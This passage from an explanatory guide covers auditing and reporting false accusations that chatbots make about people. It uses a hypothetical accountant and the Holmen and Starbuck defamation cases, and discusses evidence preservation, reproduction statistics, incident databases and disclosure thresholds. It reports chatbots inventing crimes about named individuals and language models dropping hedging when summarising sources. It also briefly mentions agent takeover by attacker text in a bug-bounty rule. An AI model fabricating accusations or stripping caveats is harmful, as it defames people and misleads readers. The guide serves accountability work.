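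| It is specific to him | The same question about control names | "It appeared in none of 8,000 answers about 40 comparable accountants." | "The provider has singled him out." |
| It persists | A new sample after the correction, tested against a tolerance | "A month after the provider announced a fix, it appeared in 7 of 200 answers, so the rate was still above 1%." | "The provider ignored his complaint." |
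| Users received it | The provider's logs, or recipients who kept the answer | "The provider's logs show that nine people received the accusation this year." | "Hundreds of potential clients have read it." |

Averdale can establish these claims in any order. For example, one client's testimony can prove that a user received the accusation even if nobody has yet measured how often the model makes it.

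"Reproducible" is the easiest of these terms to misuse, because it covers both an accusation the model repeated on the second attempt and one it repeated only on the 2,000th. The number of attempts belongs in the same sentence as the word. Most of the other overstatements come from leaving out a detail such as the question asked, the date or the service.

### What to save

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
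| The full conversation, from the first message | An earlier message may have supplied the accusation or asked for an invented one |
| System settings, such as web search, temperature, effort and any system prompt | Each of them can change the rate |
| The service and the exact model identifier, as requested and as returned | The provider can replace the model behind a familiar name |
| The date and time, with the time zone | The provider needs them to find the answer in its logs |
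| The state of the account, including memory, saved instructions and location | Another person can't repeat the test without knowing them |
| Copies of any sources the answer cites | Web pages change, and only a copy can show whether the accusation came from one |
| Every failed attempt, including refusals and errors | Without them, one accusation in two attempts looks the same as one in 2,000 |
| The coding rules, with the date of each version | Readers can check that the auditor wrote them before seeing the answers |
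| The raw answers, with each coder's labels | Someone who prefers a different rule can recount |

A client who comes across the accusation on her phone won't save all of this, but she can copy the whole conversation, note the time and leave the original in her account. If she deletes it, perhaps because she is embarrassed to have asked, Averdale could lose its best evidence.

An auditor can also give a third party a hash of the saved files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the files still produce the same hash later, nobody has changed them since the third party received it, although they may not have been genuine to begin with.

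A transcript of a chatbot's answer should keep the exact wording. If someone tidies "he apparently has a conviction" into "he has a conviction", a hedged assertion becomes a plain one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets a similar rule for copying news articles and court documents into the database, a public archive of reported harms. It tells editors to remove menus and advertisements but never to paraphrase or "improve" the text, and it advises keeping the original file if it is hard to convert.

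### Proving that an answer is genuine

A screenshot is easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and screenshot the result. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier message such as "Invent a scandal about an accountant". Atherton and McGregor accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it, but advise editors to avoid screenshots "with no recoverable provenance".

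The undated screenshot in the Holmen case has a clear provenance and is very unlikely to be forged. A named man and a known organisation submitted the answer in a formal complaint, and OpenAI attributed the case to an earlier version of ChatGPT.

Some providers let users create a share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's website. This copy is much harder to forge than an image, but it may not show the user's saved instructions or information carried over from other conversations. The user or the provider can also delete it, so it is safest to have an independent archive or witness record the page first.

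Interface logs are files in which an auditor's program records each request and response, often with an identification number from the provider. They contain more detail than a share link, but the auditor could edit them. The provider can check the logs by comparing the identification numbers with its own records, if it has kept those records.

If someone else independently replicates the result by asking the same question and getting the same accusation, readers no longer have to trust the first auditor about what the chatbot can produce. But replication doesn't authenticate the original screenshot, because a forger could happen to invent an accusation that the chatbot sometimes makes. This is quite likely when the question is leading. In Averdale's audit, a leading question produced the accusation about almost any accountant.

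The best evidence for a single output is an archived share link together with a statement from the person who received it. The best evidence for a measured rate is a full set of logs and a similar result from a second team.

### When nobody can reproduce the answer

Suppose the provider replies that its staff asked "Who is Colin Averdale?" 20 times and never saw the accusation. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of this is

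(1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The staff would miss the accusation 54% of the time, even if the screenshot was genuine and nothing had changed since. Their 20 answers rule out a rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, which is reasonable evidence against a high rate. They are very weak evidence that the screenshot is fake.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. Say a journalist initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the screenshot is a forgery. If it is, and the chatbot never makes the accusation, 20 harmless answers are certain. If it is genuine and the rate is 3%, they have a 54% chance. The probability of forgery after the test is

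0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.54) ≈ 0.17

The journalist should be a little more suspicious, but should still think that the screenshot is probably genuine.

More attempts to reproduce the falsehood don't necessarily settle the question, because nobody knows how often the model asserts it. If the rate is 3%, 200 harmless answers in a row would be very surprising. If it is 0.1%, they would occur 82% of the time, so the journalist's suspicion of the claim should rise only from 10% to 12%. If the provider has changed the model in the meantime, new answers are even weaker evidence about the old one.

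A provider that reports a failed reproduction should give the same details as an accuser, including the exact wording, the number of attempts, the dates and the model version. If the provider says only "We could not reproduce this", readers can't tell whether it made two attempts or 20,000.

### How incident databases admit and word a claim

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. They don't ask how often the system produces the output at issue.

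An incident claim needs evidence that the false answer had consequences. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check, for example, whether someone relied on the answer, and they count reputational injury as harm. The client's screenshot would therefore probably qualify if a public source documented it, because she read the accusation and hired someone other than Averdale. The audit probably wouldn't qualify by itself, since the guide normally excludes errors that remain inside testing, so the database could omit even a carefully measured rate of 3%.

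That policy makes sense for an archive of harms, but it means that the number of entries can't serve as an error rate. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to compare systems' safety by incident counts without knowing how much people use each system. Report counts can mislead too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 998*, the Holmen record, has three press reports, from the BBC, Australia's ABC and the Guardian. All three cover the same complaint, so they are not separate observations of ChatGPT making the accusation.

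The record's title is "ChatGPT Allegedly Defamed Norwegian User by Inventing Child Homicide and Imprisonment". The guide recommends that editors use words like "allegedly" for contested claims but state formal court findings and company admissions directly. An accompanying note marks the record's date, 15 August 2024, as approximate.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated system. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its events from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. One language model filters out unrelated events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models also classify each article about an event, and the event gets the most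 common label. A third model writes the title and summary using the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets. The OECD doesn't independently verify the information, and its system for outside submissions is still in development.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a complaint and the court ruling that follows months later could become two entries.

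### How "alleged" became "shown to millions"

In the Starbuck case, the OECD's monitor presented an assumption as a fact. OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* describes the July 2026 decision to let the lawsuit proceed. Its explanation first calls the statements alleged, but then describes the harm as "direct and materialized" because the statements "were shown to millions of users". It adds that the legal proceeding "confirms the seriousness of the allegations".

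The court did not confirm this. Adams was only assuming that the allegations were true, and wrote that the court meant to convey "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". The chatbot's own unverified count of its users was repeated in a complaint and a court opinion, and then appeared in a public record as an established fact.

Adams gave this warning once, near the start, and explained that the opinion wouldn't always repeat the word "alleged". A summary of a later paragraph can therefore quote the opinion accurately and still omit the warning. The OECD's entry also names Google's Bard as the chatbot responsible and mentions links to white supremacy. Those allegations date from 2023 and are not among the 22 statements in the lawsuit, all of which came after Google merged Bard into Gemini. The entry does label its text as AI-generated and warn readers not to report it as the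 OECD's official view.

Other evidence suggests that when language models misreport a source, they often do so by leaving out such caution. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to extract responses to AI incidents from 9,705 news articles, each representing one entry in AIID, the OECD monitor or a third repository. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their articles and judged 87% faithful. Most of the others dropped the article's hedging or attribution rather than misstating what someone did.

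The study also found a mismatch in its own data on the Holmen case. Its classifier had labelled the case as involving a restriction on an AI system, but the restriction reported in the article was Apple's suspension of a news summary tool in the UK. The mistake was in the study's label, not in AIID's record. Anyone who only counted labels would have wrongly credited OpenAI with restricting a system in response to the case. The case also appears in both AIID and the OECD monitor, and the study didn't remove such duplicates, so one event can count twice.

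A journalist or auditor who finds an incident in a database should check the original conversation, complaint or judgment before repeating the claim.

### Do reporting rules ask how often it happens?

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it establishes that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Ordinary chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether a false accusation against one person would count as a serious incident. The most plausible argument that it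 would is probably that the accusation breached data protection law, as noyb argued in the Holmen case.

Rules for reporting flaws are more likely than rules for reporting harms to call for evidence that a problem recurs. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in which participants reported flaws in the language model OLMo. A security engineer first submitted single prompts that had produced harmful answers. The paper notes that these may reflect a systematic problem or just selective sampling. It recommends that developers focus on systematic violations of the model card, which describes a model and its intended uses, while giving some recognition to single examples.

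Infosecurity Magazine reported that in March 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that pays researchers who find safety problems in its products. If an attacker's text can take control of a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. More generally, issues must be "consistently reproducible", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

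*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, calls the 50% threshold "far too high" because a flaw can do great damage even if it works in only one scenario. It notes that the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, though it says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust.

The threshold can at least be tested with few attempts. If a behaviour occurred exactly half the time, five successes in five attempts would happen only 3% of the time, so five out of five is good evidence of a higher rate. But a similar rule for false accusations would exclude the one against Averdale, even though a 3% rate means about nine accusations a year if 300 people ask who he is in that time.

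### How high the threshold should be

The best argument for a low threshold is that the people a chatbot accuses usually can't run an audit. Collecting 200 short answers through a developer interface would probably cost only a few dollars, but Averdale would also need to choose control names, write coding rules, find independent coders and calculate intervals. By the time he had learned to do this, the provider might have withdrawn the model. He also shouldn't have to prove a pattern to complain about an answer that has already lost him a client.

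The case for a high threshold is that someone who asks enough questions will probably find a falsehood, even if the model rarely produces one. Suppose a chatbot invents a crime in one of every 10,000 answers about any given person. A rival company that asks about 200 people, 100 times each, has an 86% chance of getting at least one false accusation. It could publish a genuine screenshot of that answer, present it as typical, and leave out the other 19,999.

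These arguments concern different uses of a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several, including discovering new risks, preventing repeated harm, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. A single well-documented answer can reveal a new risk, but an insurer needs to know how often the harm occurs.

One authentic answer should be enough to open a case. The provider can then search its logs and ask the chatbot the same question a few hundred times, which is far easier for it than for Averdale. One answer is also enough for a journalist to report that it occurred, with the date and the question. Anyone who claims that the chatbot makes the accusation often, or more often than a competitor's chatbot, should have a planned sample and publish the failed attempts. The same applies to a provider that claims the accusation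 is rare.

### Publishing the evidence without spreading the accusation

Publishing an incident claim can do more harm than the chatbot did. The chatbot might show the accusation against Averdale to nine people a year, while a newspaper article could show it to 100,000. The article would call it false, but some readers would remember only his name and the word "fraud". A chatbot with web search could also find the article and repeat the accusation without the correction.

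The BBC published noyb's screenshot with a text description that repeats ChatGPT's whole answer. Such descriptions help readers who can't see the image, but they also put the full accusation into text that search engines and chatbots can read. Holmen had chosen to make his case public, but Averdale may prefer a private correction, so the auditor should ask him before publishing anything that identifies him.

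Atherton and McGregor recommend leaving out the names of harmed people who are incidental to the story. They allow naming people who are central to an event or act publicly as complainants, so naming Holmen is consistent with their advice. They also warn researchers not to identify private individuals just because their names appear in a source or database.

For Averdale, the auditor could publish the prompts with "[name]" in place of his name, the coding rules, the counts and a general description such as "a false claim of a criminal conviction". The auditor might also have to remove his town and profession, since together they could identify him. The raw answers could go to an independent checker under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish their hash so that others can later confirm the files are unchanged. Readers would then have to trust the checker, but that loss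 of openness is small compared with the harm of publishing hundreds of answers about a private person.

If Averdale wants to be named, the article should open by saying that records show no conviction, and repeat only as much of the accusation as readers need. Invented details such as a court, date or prison sentence make the accusation more vivid and easier to believe. Any image of the model's answer should include the correction, because people will share the image without the article.
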